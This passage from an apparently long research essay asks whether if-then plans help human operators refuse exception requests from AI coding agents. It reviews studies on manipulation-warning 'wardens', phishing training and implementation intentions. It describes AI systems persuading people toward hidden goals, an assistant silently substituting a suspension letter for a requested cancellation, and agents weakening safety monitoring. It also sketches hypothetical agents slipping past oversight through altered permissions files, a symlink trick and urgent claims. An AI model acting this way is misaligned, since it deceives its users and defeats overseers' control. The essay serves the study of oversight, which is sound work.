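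Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models played the people making the decisions. Persuading models with a hidden goal succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden and 12.3% with one. Even wardens much weaker than the persuading model helped, which matters if overseers have to watch systems more capable than their own tools. Full explanations worked much better than a bare notice of risk. Simulated people are a doubtful substitute for real ones, though, because in most of the tasks they followed the warden's advice against manipulative systems more closely than the human participants did.

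The human participants were 30 years old on average and had no particular training in overseeing AI systems. None of their tasks involved enforcing an employer's rule. A trained operator might do better because she knows what is in a home directory, or worse after months of harmless requests from an agent she has come to rely on.

### Comparing a plan with the warden

The warden result is a change in a success rate, while the research on plans reports effect sizes. A common conversion puts them on the same scale. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a success rate of 65.4% means odds of 0.654 / 0.346, or 1.89 to 1. An effect of size d changes the natural logarithm of the odds by about 1.81 × d. If a plan helps people resist, then

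ln(new odds) = ln(1.89) − 1.81 × d.

With d = 0.27, this gives 0.637 − 0.489 = 0.148. The new odds are therefore 1.16 to 1, a success rate of 54%. The other rows of the table use the same formula, except that the warden's d is calculated backwards from its measured result.

| Protection | d | Success rate of a system with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% |
| Plan, all outcomes after Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 59% |
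| Plan, tests of behaviour, uncorrected | 0.27 | 54% |
| Plan, all outcomes, uncorrected | 0.36 | 50% |
| Plan, 2006 estimate | 0.65 | 37% |
| Warden, as measured | 0.81 | 30% |

If the 2006 estimate is too high, a plan might stop between 6 and 16 out of 100 bad requests that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with the 35 that the warden stopped. These numbers depend a little on the conversion. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, as the earlier table of success rates did, gives 60%, 55% and 51% for the three lower plan estimates and a d of about 0.9 for the warden.

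The rows for plans come from other behaviours, such as exercising and eating better, mostly among people who wanted the outcome and had nobody arguing against it, so they are not predictions. A plan might do worse against an agent that attacks the reasons for having it, or better because the operator's cue is easy to see and her response takes one click. The table is useful mainly for planning an experiment, since a trial large enough to detect the warden's effect could easily miss a plan's.

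The table also leaves out false refusals. If honest requests would otherwise succeed 90% of the time, a plan with d = 0.27 that made people equally wary of honest and dishonest requests would cut that to about 85%.

### What researchers have done with plans

No published experiment seems to have given people an if-then plan, a rule or a script for resisting an AI system and then measured whether they resisted. The briefings in the Paris experiment described kinds of manipulation in advance but didn't tie particular responses to particular moments. In some of the simulated conversations, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the warden with a standing instruction for the AI model making the decision to watch for flattery, urgency and attempts to obtain exceptions, and to respond by asking for verification, pushing back or declining. This instruction is almost an if-then plan, and it worked fairly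 well, although several wardens worked better. But an AI model's success in following a written instruction is very weak evidence that a person would remember one.

In the one large experiment that used if-then plans (implementation intentions) with people, the AI used them to persuade. They were one of eight approaches to getting people to sign that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in their second experiment. This approach raised signing by 21.2 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. An approach that combined all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points, and the least effective one by 16.2, so the planning itself can't have added more than a few points. Even so, an agent could use the same technique on the operator. It might ask her to agree that if the build fails once more, she will open the home directory. She might agree while the request still seemed hypothetical, and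 she would then have a plan to break the rule.

A plan and a warden could also work together. Smith and colleagues point out that people who learn that an AI is manipulating them may not know how to respond. A plan could supply the response: "If the warden warns me about a request, then I will refer it to the security team." The operator wouldn't have to recognise manipulation herself, and the cue would be hard to miss. Her false refusals would then depend on how often the warden was wrong, so quick referrals would matter here too.

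### Changing the letter instead of the mind

A system can also change the outcome of a decision without arguing for the change. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied people who had already made a decision and asked an AI assistant to carry it out. In an online role-play, 360 Americans managed a $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Then the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant gave each participant one of six replies, chosen at random, that Yang had written beforehand.

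| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 88% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's own earlier reason | 47% | 47% |
| Questioned the decision without citing that reason | 55% | 55% |
| Openly resisted | 60% | 60% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its opinion | 61% | 61% |
| Wrote a different letter | 87% | 12% |

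The different letter suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and nothing marked the change. Of the 60 people who received it, 45 (75%) sent it without editing it. On average, this group was no more likely to say that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind than people whose assistant had done as they asked.

The 75% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. Even among people whose assistant complied, 43% said the same, despite having signed the statement. Many of the 34 may therefore have had second thoughts and been glad of a softer letter. The clearest cases of people being fooled are the other 11, who still said that they wanted to cancel.

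Participants in that experiment didn't interact with a live model, but Yang found that real models also substitute letters. In one test, the user talked through taking a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses from six AI models, only nine carried out the decision. Another 36 contained an email announcing a pause or a delay instead, and the remaining 45 withheld the email or refused to write it.

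An if-then plan would suit the cases in which the assistant objected openly. Participants in those cases only had to repeat their instruction to get the letter they had asked for, but many never sent a letter. The plan "If the assistant questions my decision, then I will repeat my instruction" might have helped those who still wanted to cancel, but it would also have rushed anyone who had good reason to reconsider.

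The same plan would not help with a substituted letter, because the assistant never questions the decision. The operator could have this problem after she successfully refuses the request for the home directory. She tells the agent to write a permissions file that covers only the project folder, but the file it writes also opens the home directory. The agent has made no further request and given no reasons, so a plan cued by either would not start. Her cue would have to be her own action: "If I am about to approve a permissions file, then I will read the list of folders it opens." A program that checks the list against the rule would be more reliable.

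## Field studies of scripted responses at work

An operator can easily check the list of folders in a permissions file on the day she decides to do it, but she also has to do it months later, when a client is waiting and she has no reason to think this file differs from the last fifty. Field studies of fraud, phishing and flying show how well people at work follow a prepared response.

### Strangers on the phone and at the door

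Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, had four students phone 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The caller claimed that the researcher's computer was sending out spam, that three others had already had the problem fixed that morning, and that the fix would take two or three minutes. The researcher then had to open a link, enter an employee number, and download and run a program. Unlike the clown or the commercials, the caller gave reasons, so the call resembles an exception request.

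Some departments, chosen at random, had received a leaflet about scams one or two weeks earlier. It came with a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

| Leaflet | Ran the program | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or none recalled | 12 of 26 | 46% | 29% to 65% |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 | 9% | 2% to 38% |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 | 55% | 28% to 79% |

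The paper gives no intervals, so these were calculated from its counts. It reports a significant difference between the first two rows (p = 0.03), but an exact test, which is safer with such small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The researchers also moved anyone who couldn't recall the leaflet into the comparison group. People who remember a leaflet may be more careful anyway, so the 9% may overstate the leaflet's effect. This difference can't explain the 55%, because those people remembered the leaflet too. Six of the eleven knew about scams and still ran the program.

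Bullée and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have been too abstract for anything in the call to bring it to mind. The instruction "Verify all requests" has no cue, unlike the plan "If a caller asks me to install something, then I will hang up and ring the help desk." The experiment didn't test whether the effect of such a plan would have lasted longer.

In another of Bullée's experiments, strangers visited employees in their offices and asked for their electronic keys. His summary for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that 59% of untrained employees handed over the key, compared with 37% of those who had received information about scams. University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) puts the number of employees at almost 200. Neither account gives a confidence interval or the group sizes. If the groups were equal, the interval for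 the 22-point gap would be roughly 8 to 36 points, which makes this result firmer than the telephone one. But this benefit also disappeared when more time passed between the information and the visit.

Few people expect to behave like this. When Bullée surveyed Dutch academics, none said they would install software for a cold caller, and only 3% said they would give a stranger their key. *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* similarly found that employees' intention to follow the security policy at two hospitals had no significant relationship with whether they clicked on a phishing link. Employers therefore can't learn much by asking overseers how they would handle a persuasive agent.

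Bullée also sent phishing emails to almost 600 employees. About 19% responded when the email had a generic greeting, and 29% when it used their name. An agent that has worked with an operator for weeks has much more information about her than her name.

### Learning from a fake attack

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and give some training to those who click. Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing feedback*, tested this on about 11,000 employees of a health company in Florida. Of those who clicked, half immediately saw a page telling them that they had fallen for a test and advising them how to avoid the next one, and the other half did not. Half of the employees who ignored the email got a message a week later congratulating them and asking them to report suspicious emails. Everyone got a second fake email two weeks after the first.

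| First email | Second email | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | Clicked again | 50% | 40% |
| Clicked | Reported it | 15% | 19% |
| Ignored | Clicked | 22% | 20% |
| Ignored | Reported it | 7% | 10% |

All the differences except the second were statistically significant. Judging by the percentages, about 960 people clicked on the first email, so the drop from 50% to 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 points. For people who had ignored the first email, the drop in clicking could be from almost nothing to nearly 4 points.

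Feedback was assigned at random, so it must have caused these differences. The experiment doesn't show whether people had learned something or were afraid of getting caught again. It also ended after one follow-up email, so the effect may have faded as quickly as the effect in Bullée's study did. Even with feedback, four in ten of those who had clicked did so again within two weeks.

Punishment had a larger effect in a trial that Bender and colleagues describe. Employees who fell for a fake email received a visit from the security team, lost network access for a while, had to explain themselves in writing and were told that their appraisal might suffer. This cut their failure rate on the next test by 25 percentage points, though they still failed about twice as often as people who had passed the first one. Punishing overseers this way might reduce wrongly granted exceptions, but it would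 probably also increase false refusals, since nobody would be punished for refusing.

Ordinary phishing training has a poor record. In one trial with 1,359 employees, offering training to people who had clicked on a simulated phishing email made no significant difference. At an American healthcare institution, employees were already improving with repeated tests, and a compulsory course didn't make them improve any faster. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) points out that some studies found an improvement even though most participants never read the training material. The test itself may have served as a reminder.

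Studies without a comparison group can easily make training look better than it is. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a test of 25,579 email users at a South African institution. Of the people who reacted unsafely in the first week, 976 did not do so in the second. But Bender and colleagues note that fewer people were using their email by then. Some of the 976 may not have seen the second message, and others would have done better by chance.

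The kind of training may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* also describes a field experiment with 355 students and university employees, in which mindfulness training made people less likely to fall for phishing than no training or additional training in rules. Bullée and Junger (2020), in *Social engineering*, pooled 19 studies with 23,146 participants and found that the interventions that worked were fairly intensive and had a specific focus. A page of general advice for overseers would not be intensive or specific.

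### Playing the attacker

Chen (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Improve Security and Privacy Intervention Design*, tested more intensive training with 105 university employees. One group discussed real phishing emails and how they would respond to them. Another played hackers, writing a phishing email and sending it with two genuine ones to a second team, which had to pick out the fake. A third group had no training. Everyone later received three simulated phishing emails.

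The training made no difference to clicking, because almost nobody clicked. There were ten clicks on 315 emails, spread evenly across the groups. But employees in each trained group reported 45% of the fake emails to the IT team, compared with 17% in the untrained group. The reporting result is more useful for the operator, because her plan is to refuse requests and also refer them to the security team.

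The experiment has some weaknesses as a causal test. Chen had told everyone to expect three fake emails that month, which may explain why so few people clicked. Part of the untrained group came from time slots that too few people had signed up for, so assignment wasn't fully random. And the training sessions took more than an hour and involved talking to colleagues, either of which could have made people more likely to report.

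Employees may also stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it. In an earlier study in the same dissertation, one highly motivated employee wrote to the researchers a month after taking part: "I have now finally stopped reporting phishing emails." The same kinds of message kept arriving, and the employee felt that nobody was using the reports. If the operator keeps referring requests and never hears back, she could stop following her plan too.

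Neither Bender nor Chen measured how often employees reported or ignored genuine emails. An employee who deleted every email would do very well on a phishing test. An operator who refused every request would do equally well if her employer tested her only with bad requests.

### If-then plans outside the laboratory

A few trials have used if-then plans for security, though with consumers rather than employees. Story, Smullen and colleagues (2020), in *From Intent to Action*, encouraged 411 iPhone owners to pay with Apple Pay, which hides their card number from shops' payment terminals. A week later, 8.7% of those who had read only a short description of Apple Pay said they had used it. So did 18.3% of those who had also read about card fraud and how Apple Pay protects against it, and 27.2% of those who had read all this and written down where they would use it.

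The plan's own contribution was therefore 8.9 points, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 19 (p = 0.085). This result is promising but inconclusive, and it relies on people's own reports. Of the people who wrote a plan, 88.5% visited a place they had named, but only 25.2% used Apple Pay there. Many couldn't have done so because they had never set it up, and about half of all participants still hadn't by the end of the study. The operator would have the same problem if she planned to refer a request and then couldn't find the form.

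The Tor Project's *Boosting Adoption of Tor Browser Using Behavioral Science* describes a trial with 537 people of ways to encourage the use of Tor, a web browser that hides who is visiting a site. Planning which activities to use Tor for had no significant effect. Some participants also planned how to handle common problems, such as requesting a new connection when a site was extremely slow. Among people who had run into problems, 65.9% of those with this extra plan used Tor in the following week, compared with 42.3% of those without it. This advantage had disappeared by the final follow-up, when 41.5% of those with the extra plan and 47.6% of those without it used Tor.

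People who made the extra plan also learned how to solve the problems, which might have helped even without planning. As with Apple Pay, the obstacles were inconvenience and forgetting rather than argument.

In the clearest trial with professionals, *Promoting the Self-Regulation of Stress in Health Care Providers*, Gollwitzer, Mayer and colleagues (2018) recruited nurses across Germany for an online programme on stress. The nurses named a wish for less stress at work, imagined the best outcome and the main obstacle, and made an if-then plan to overcome the obstacle. For example, a nurse who tended to snap at unreasonable patients might plan to tell herself to step back and stay calm whenever she felt the urge. The researchers asked the nurses to repeat the exercise every day for three weeks.

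Of the 129 nurses who started, 105 completed the final questionnaires. Those who had learned the exercise reported about a third of a standard deviation less stress than those who had only written down a wish. The difference was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.019) but not after (p = 0.057). Since the exercise combined a plan with a good deal of imagining, the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the plan.

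A third group learned the same exercise and also made an if-then plan for when and where to do it each day. These nurses did no better than those who had only written down a wish. Gollwitzer and colleagues think the most important reason may be that the nurses had only just heard of the exercise and weren't committed to doing it daily. The researchers had chosen that goal for them, much as the operator's employer chose the folder rule.

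Other studies of health professionals have mostly assessed whether they would accept such plans. Keyworth, Vogt and colleagues, in *Acceptability of an online theory‐based intervention to support healthcare professionals' delivery*, found that professionals broadly accepted a short planning tool for helping patients change their habits. *A Technological Innovation to Reduce Prescribing Errors Based on Implementation Intentions* lists successful uses in nursing practice and vaccination, but its own study assessed whether a tool for prescribers was acceptable and practical. Neither paper shows that plans help a professional refuse someone who is pressing them to agree.

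### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines have a rule that resembles an if-then plan. By a set height, often 1,000 feet, a landing aircraft should be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is "unstable" and the pilots should go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing and trying again. The cue is measurable, pilots practise the response in simulators, and nobody on board has the job of arguing against going around.

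Pilots rarely follow the rule to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. In its survey of more than 2,000 pilots, those who had continued an unstable approach tended to recall seeing less risk, and discussing the approach less with the other pilot, than those who had gone around. Many pilots also thought their airline's criteria were unrealistic, and managers often let violations pass.

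Flight recorders provide good evidence that pilots continue their approaches, but they don't record why. The survey relied on memory, and pilots who landed well may remember the approach as less risky than it felt at the time. Pilots who went around may also have faced worse approaches. A simulator experiment could assign approaches at random, but the pilots would not have real passengers with connections to catch.

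Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so each violation seems to confirm that the rule is too strict. Going around is also risky, because crews rarely do it and sometimes handle it badly. The project therefore recommended criteria that pilots would find realistic, clearer calls between the two pilots, and more consistent management. These are sensible ideas, but an airline that adopted them all at once couldn't tell which one had raised compliance.

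The low rate shows that a clear cue and a practised response aren't enough when people doubt the rule. The operator may come to doubt hers in the same way if she grants a few exceptions and nothing bad happens. The rate doesn't show that if-then plans fail, since a company rule isn't the same as a plan that a pilot has made and wants to keep.

### Approving what an agent asks for

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This figure doesn't measure how often users decided wrongly. If an operator receives 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and refuses 70, her approval rate is 93% whether she refused all ten dangerous requests or approved them all.

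Approval also changes with experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

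These figures can't show that experience causes the change. People who disliked the agent may have stopped using it, and those who stayed may have given it different work. Some may have learned, correctly, that it was reliable on their projects, and others may have got tired of clicking. The reason hardly matters for the operator's plan, because if she turns on automatic approval, the agent no longer asks, and a plan that begins "if the agent asks for access" is never triggered.

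An employer could learn more by planting test requests among the real ones, as in the phishing tests. These would include requests the folder rule is meant to stop and safe ones that a sensible overseer would allow or refer to someone else. If the employer randomly chose which overseers made a plan, it could measure how the plan affected both how often they allowed requests they should have stopped and how often they refused safe ones.

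Planted requests would still miss anything an agent does without asking. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, so no person received an argument that could have triggered a scripted reply.

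## Experiments in which plans backfire

A plan does nothing if its cue never appears, and it can also leave people worse off than if they had only had a goal. Gollwitzer, Parks-Stamm and colleagues (2007), in *Flexible Tenacity in Goal Pursuit*, asked whether the plans that help people succeed also make them less flexible. *How to maximize implementation intention effects* cites that chapter as evidence that they don't, but several experiments, some by the same group of researchers, have found that they sometimes do.

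### Missing what the plan doesn't name

In *Action Control by Implementation Intentions*, Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) played a story at high speed to 56 New York students and asked them to type the first letter of every five-letter word. The experimenter told all the students that the most common five-letter words were "Laura" and "mouse", and showed them which keys to press. Some students also received an if-then plan for each of the two words. The table shows how many words the students identified on average.

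| Words in the story | Goal only | Goal and if-then plans |
|---|---|---|
| "Laura" and "mouse" (23 in total) | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| Other five-letter words (22 in total) | 12.4 | 10.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but they cancelled out, so each group caught about 32 words in total. These differences probably arose because attention is limited, and a plan draws it towards the chosen cue and away from everything else.

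In a second experiment, 58 students listened for words beginning with D and typed how many letters each one had. This time the words were easy to spot and the counting was the hard part. Students with plans for "Danny" and "dragon" did better on those words (19.8 against 16.8) and no worse on the other D-words (12.4 against 11.6). Parks-Stamm and colleagues conclude that a narrow cue is risky mainly when opportunities to act are hard to spot. That seems right, though the two experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody varied the difficulty of spotting the words within a single experiment.

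A folder path in an access request is about as easy to spot as the letter D, but one bad line in a long configuration file is harder to spot, more like a five-letter word in a story read too fast.

Masicampo and Baumeister (2012) found a similar drawback to planning in a task without that kind of time pressure. According to the 2021 review by Bieleke and colleagues, 102 students visited a series of websites and answered questions about each. They also had to find the actor Bill Murray's year of birth, on any site they liked. Some planned to look it up when they reached IMDb, a film database. These students did better than the others if they reached IMDb. But when the only useful site on their route was Wikipedia, the students without a plan were more likely to find the answer.

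People may also notice an opportunity but not take it. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe an experiment by Häfner (2000) in which participants had to fill in a questionnaire at the end of the session. Partway through, the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter said a technician would need about five minutes. Of the participants who had only the goal of filling in the questionnaire, 57% used the time to do it, compared with 34% of those who had also planned when to do it. Almost everyone had noticed the opportunity, but 38% thought the experimenter wouldn't want them to take it. Without those people, the two groups no longer differed.

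Leaving people out because of something they said afterwards can distort a comparison, but the explanation is plausible. An operator whose employer gave her the plan may treat it as an order. She could see that a request is harmless and still refuse it because she thinks her employer wants her to. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer also report that people who feel that others expect them to be perfect and who are very sensitive to criticism made less progress with a plan than without one. Some overseers are probably like that, especially where they could lose their job over a mistake.

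A planned cue can interfere with other work too. In two studies by Wieber and Sassenberg (2006), people did worse at a second task when cues from an earlier plan appeared in it, because the cues kept catching their attention. An operator whose plan uses file paths as a cue might be distracted by them while checking a code change for a different flaw.

### Acting on a lookalike

People rarely meet exactly the situation they planned for, so a useful plan has to carry over to similar ones. Brewster and colleagues (2016) put 139 British drivers in a realistic simulator, where they met situations that often lead to speeding, such as getting stuck behind a slow vehicle. Some drivers had planned how to avoid speeding in those exact situations. Others had planned for similar ones, such as stationary traffic, or for quite different ones, such as a traffic light turning red. Bieleke and colleagues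 report that plans for the same or similar situations reduced speeding compared with reading road safety messages, but plans for different situations did not.

The same carry-over is harmful when a similar case needs a different response. In *More than planned*, Bieleke, Legrand and colleagues tested this by having participants sort shapes with two keys. One key was for empty rectangles and filled triangles, and the other was for filled rectangles and empty triangles. Some participants planned to press the correct key as quickly as possible when they saw one particular shape, such as an empty square. The others only intended to sort that shape quickly. The table shows how often they pressed the correct key.

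| Shape on the screen | Goal only | If-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| The planned shape | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Similar shape, same key | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Similar shape, other key | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| Different shape, same key | 90.5% | 83.7% |
| Different shape, other key | 93.2% | 92.3% |

Planners were almost a tenth of a second faster on the planned shape, with no significant loss of accuracy. But when a similar shape required the other key, they made errors 9.5% of the time instead of 5.7%. The researchers compare this to a slip of habit, like taking the usual route to work on a Saturday. Planners also made more errors when a different-looking shape required the planned key (16.3% instead of 9.5%).

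A harmless request that looks like a forbidden one resembles the similar shape that needs the other key, and the error there is a false refusal. A harmful request that looks like routine work resembles the different shape that needs the planned key, where the error is wrongly granting an exception. In this experiment, planning made both errors more common, rather than reducing one and increasing the other, and the increase was larger for the error that corresponds to wrongly granting an exception.

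This result warrants caution. It comes from 80 women, after the researchers excluded 13 whose accuracy was close to guessing. An earlier experiment with 61 women and an easier version of the task found no significant difference between planners and the others on either kind of shape. Parks-Stamm and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Webb and Sheeran in which planners responded faster to the right cue and were no more likely to respond to a similar but wrong one. The sorters were trying to answer as quickly as possible and took less than a second on average. The operator has time to check a request again, although she may not do so by her fortieth request of the afternoon.

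### Keeping a faulty plan

A plan can also be wrong from the start. In a study described by Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, Jaudas, Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2006) asked people to find the shortest way through a series of mazes. A green arrow appeared at some junctions. The experimenters said it marked a shortcut, but it was right only 30% of the time. Some participants planned to press a button quickly whenever they saw the arrow, while others had only the goal. When participants had to judge their own progress, those with the plan were slower to give up on the arrow. This difference disappeared when the experimenter told them outright that they were failing.

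Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer suggest that planners respond so quickly, and with so little thought, that they don't re-examine the plan. Their account gives no figures for the two groups, so it doesn't show how much slower the planners were.

Like the people who got no feedback, the operator rarely finds out what a refused request would have led to. If the folder rule has become pointless, a plan might keep her applying it longer than she otherwise would, at least while she still believes in the rule.

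But a plan that is usually wrong can still be a good one for her. Suppose that seven out of ten requests outside the folder are legitimate, so that refusing is right only 30% of the time, like the arrow, and that wrongly granting a request does ten times as much harm as rightly granting one does good, as in the earlier calculation. Refusing all ten then forgoes seven units of gain and avoids thirty units of loss. To judge the plan, she therefore needs to know how many harmless requests she refused and also what harm the others would have done, which is much harder to find out.

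### Several plans at once

Bieleke and colleagues warn in their review that extra plans can make planning less effective. They cite a study of unhealthy snacking by Verhoeven and colleagues (2013) on planning for several situations, and one by Vinkers and colleagues (2015) on adding a "Plan B". The warning would apply to an employer who is worried about missed cues and writes a separate plan for every trick an agent could try.

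Having several goals may also cause trouble. Medical Xpress' *When does planning interfere with achieving our goals?* (2012) reports on research by Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller, who found that although specific plans help people with a single goal, consumers with many goals get overwhelmed. The operator has several goals too, since she wants to protect the keys, finish the build, keep the client happy and go home.

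Yet some people have benefited from making several plans. The tennis players who planned how to handle nerves and irritation made four plans each, and still received higher performance ratings from themselves, their coaches and their teammates than players without plans did. Having all the plans serve one goal, as theirs did, may help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the snackers' plans served one goal too.

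Epton and Armitage (2017) compared one broad cue with many narrow ones. They gave 133 British office workers a sheet for planning more physical activity. In one version, workers matched ten specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, with ten ways of coping. The other version listed the same ten ways of coping but only one obstacle, the temptation not to be active. Two months later, workers who had planned with either version reported being more active, while those who had only ticked the relevant items without linking them reported being less active. The number of obstacles made no difference, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of this size, and activity was measured by questionnaire.

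This gives the operator some support for using a single broad cue, such as "if a request would change what the agent can read". That cue would cover the home directory, a copied settings file and many cases nobody thought of. It would also cover more harmless requests, and she would have to work out what each request does before she knew whether the plan applied, whereas she could recognise a folder path immediately. I would still prefer the broad cue where referrals are quick, because harmless requests would then be delayed only a little.

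### When planners change course

People who make if-then plans don't stick to them in every situation. One theory of effort holds that people try harder as a task gets harder, until the effort no longer seems worthwhile or success seems impossible. A plan that makes the task feel easier should therefore raise the difficulty at which they give up. Freydefont and colleagues (2016) tested this by having students track a moving circle with a mouse and click whenever a number appeared in it, while measuring their effort from the timing of their heartbeats. On a difficult version, students with plans performed as well as the others with less effort. On a very difficult version, they put in more effort, while the others put in less. Each group had only 8 to 15 students, so this is weak evidence on its own.

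The card experiments by Legrand and colleagues (2017), described earlier, fit the theory. Planners put up with noise and extra key presses but gave up the plan when sticking to it lost them money. Those students felt the consequences themselves, immediately after each choice. A false refusal may instead harm a client weeks later, and the operator may never hear of it. So she might drop her plan to save her evening, even when she ought to keep it. She might also stick to it while it does real harm to somebody else.

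Plans can also make people more persistent when they meet an unexpected obstacle. Martijn, Alberts and colleagues (2008), in *Blocked Goals, Persistent Action*, asked 131 psychology students in Maastricht to fill in an online questionnaire. Some planned when and where they would do it. When students got to the website, a message said it was out of order and to try again later. The plans had covered only the first visit, but 69% of the 36 planners who visited the site came back at least once, compared with 29% of the 31 visitors without a plan.

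In another of their experiments, with 102 students, the error message also offered an alternative that took more work, which was to download the questionnaire from a different site, fill it in and email it. Among those who saw the message, 71% of the planners did this, compared with 44% of the others. Martijn and colleagues call the difference significant on a one-sided test, but a two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.07. Comparing only the students who visited the site also weakens the experiment, because planners were more likely to visit and the two groups of visitors may have differed in other ways. Counting all the students avoids that problem. Of these, 43% of the planners and 16% of the others sent in the questionnaire, although part of this gap reflects the planners' extra visits.

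Martijn and colleagues think planners persisted because their plans had saved self-control for later. That explanation depends on the depletion theory, which has replicated poorly, but the students did come back, even if the explanation is wrong. An operator who finds the referral form offline might also try again, or ring the security team if the error page lists their number.

The Maastricht students readily took a different route, whereas the students looking up Bill Murray's year of birth missed one. This is probably because the Maastricht students learned of the alternative from the error message, while the others had to notice Wikipedia for themselves. The maze experiment fits this explanation, since planners dropped the bad arrow once somebody told them they were failing. Planners may adapt well enough to what others point out but be worse at noticing it unaided. No single experiment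 compared the two, so this is a guess from three quite different tasks.

People can also build a condition into a plan. In a study by Achtziger (2003) that Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe, participants planned not to judge football fans negatively if a tone accompanied the fan's picture. The plan affected how quickly they read positive and negative words about fans, but only when the tone sounded. The operator could similarly limit her plan to machines that hold client files. A tone is unmistakable, however, and she would need to learn from some source other than the agent whether a machine holds client files.

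### A reworded request and a real emergency

The people in these experiments were sorting shapes or visiting websites, not judging an agent's requests as the operator does, so we can only infer how the results apply to her. But the experiments suggest where her plan might fail.

Suppose an overseer has planned to refer any request for access outside the project folder. The agent then asks to create a link inside the project folder to some "shared settings". The link leads to the home directory, and if the permission system lets the agent follow it, the agent can read the passwords there. The path in the request begins with the project folder, so the request doesn't look like one for outside access. In the simulator, plans carried over to situations that resembled the planned one. Creating a link inside the folder doesn't much resemble asking for access outside it, so the overseer's plan may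 not carry over.

A plan could make her less likely to catch this request than if she had none. In the story experiment, people with a plan caught 93% of the words it named, and people without one caught 86%. For the unnamed words, the figures were 48% and 56%. If bad requests followed the same pattern, a plan would help overall only if more than about 54% of them were of the kind it names. If 90 out of 100 were of that kind, she would catch five or six more than without a plan. If only 10 were, she would catch six or seven fewer. The exact figures mean little outside that experiment, but the agent writes the requests, so it affects how many are of the named kind. Even without intending to deceive her, an agent that tries another way to get its settings file each time she refuses will move towards requests that her plan doesn't name.

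Suppose the agent writes that a backup job is overwriting clients' files in the home directory and will finish in four minutes, and that the agent needs immediate access to stop it. The message is urgent, warns of a disaster and gives a reason to skip the security team, as a manipulator's message would, but it might be true. If she has planned to refuse whenever the agent says there is no time for a referral, she will refuse whether or not it is true. A warden might well object too, given how cautious wardens were with some honest requests. The sorting experiment suggests that a plan makes this kind of mistake more likely, and here she is almost as hurried as the people sorting shapes.

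She may still be right to refuse, if agents send such messages far more often than backups go wrong. But she can also check the list of running jobs and stop the backup herself, without trusting the agent or opening the home directory to anyone. The students who needed Wikipedia suggest that a planner could overlook an option like this, and there may be nobody to point it out in those four minutes.

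## Experiments on plans to pause, check or consult

A plan can fix how a person will decide and leave the decision open. If the operator had planned to look at the list of running jobs whenever an agent reported an emergency, she would have been more likely to think of stopping the backup herself. Psychologists have tested several such plans, including plans to think again, go back over the evidence or take an outsider's view. A plan like this might spare the operator some false refusals. But it also makes her reconsider the question, which Holton warns against, while the agent can still give her more reasons.

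### Planning to think again

People tend to stick with a choice they have had to justify, even when it is going badly. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) tested two plans for countering this tendency. At the University of Hamburg, 183 people chose one of three strategies for a general knowledge test and explained their choice in writing. Some then planned to switch strategy if they got disappointing feedback. Others planned to think about how their strategy had been going.

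After twenty screens of questions, all the participants learned that they had done rather poorly on the first ten. Half of them had scored on nine of the last ten screens, and the other half on only one. The table shows how many switched.

| Preparation | Recent results poor | Recent results good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Goal of using the best strategy | 39% | 36% |
| Plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
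| Plan to think about how it was going | 70% | 35% |

People who had planned to switch did so about equally often whether or not their results had improved. Those who had planned to think took the recent results into account, as an employer would want an overseer to do. Each cell had only about 23 people. The difference between 70% and 35% was significant (p = 0.02), but the test of whether recent results mattered more to those who had planned to think than to the rest just missed significance (p = 0.07).

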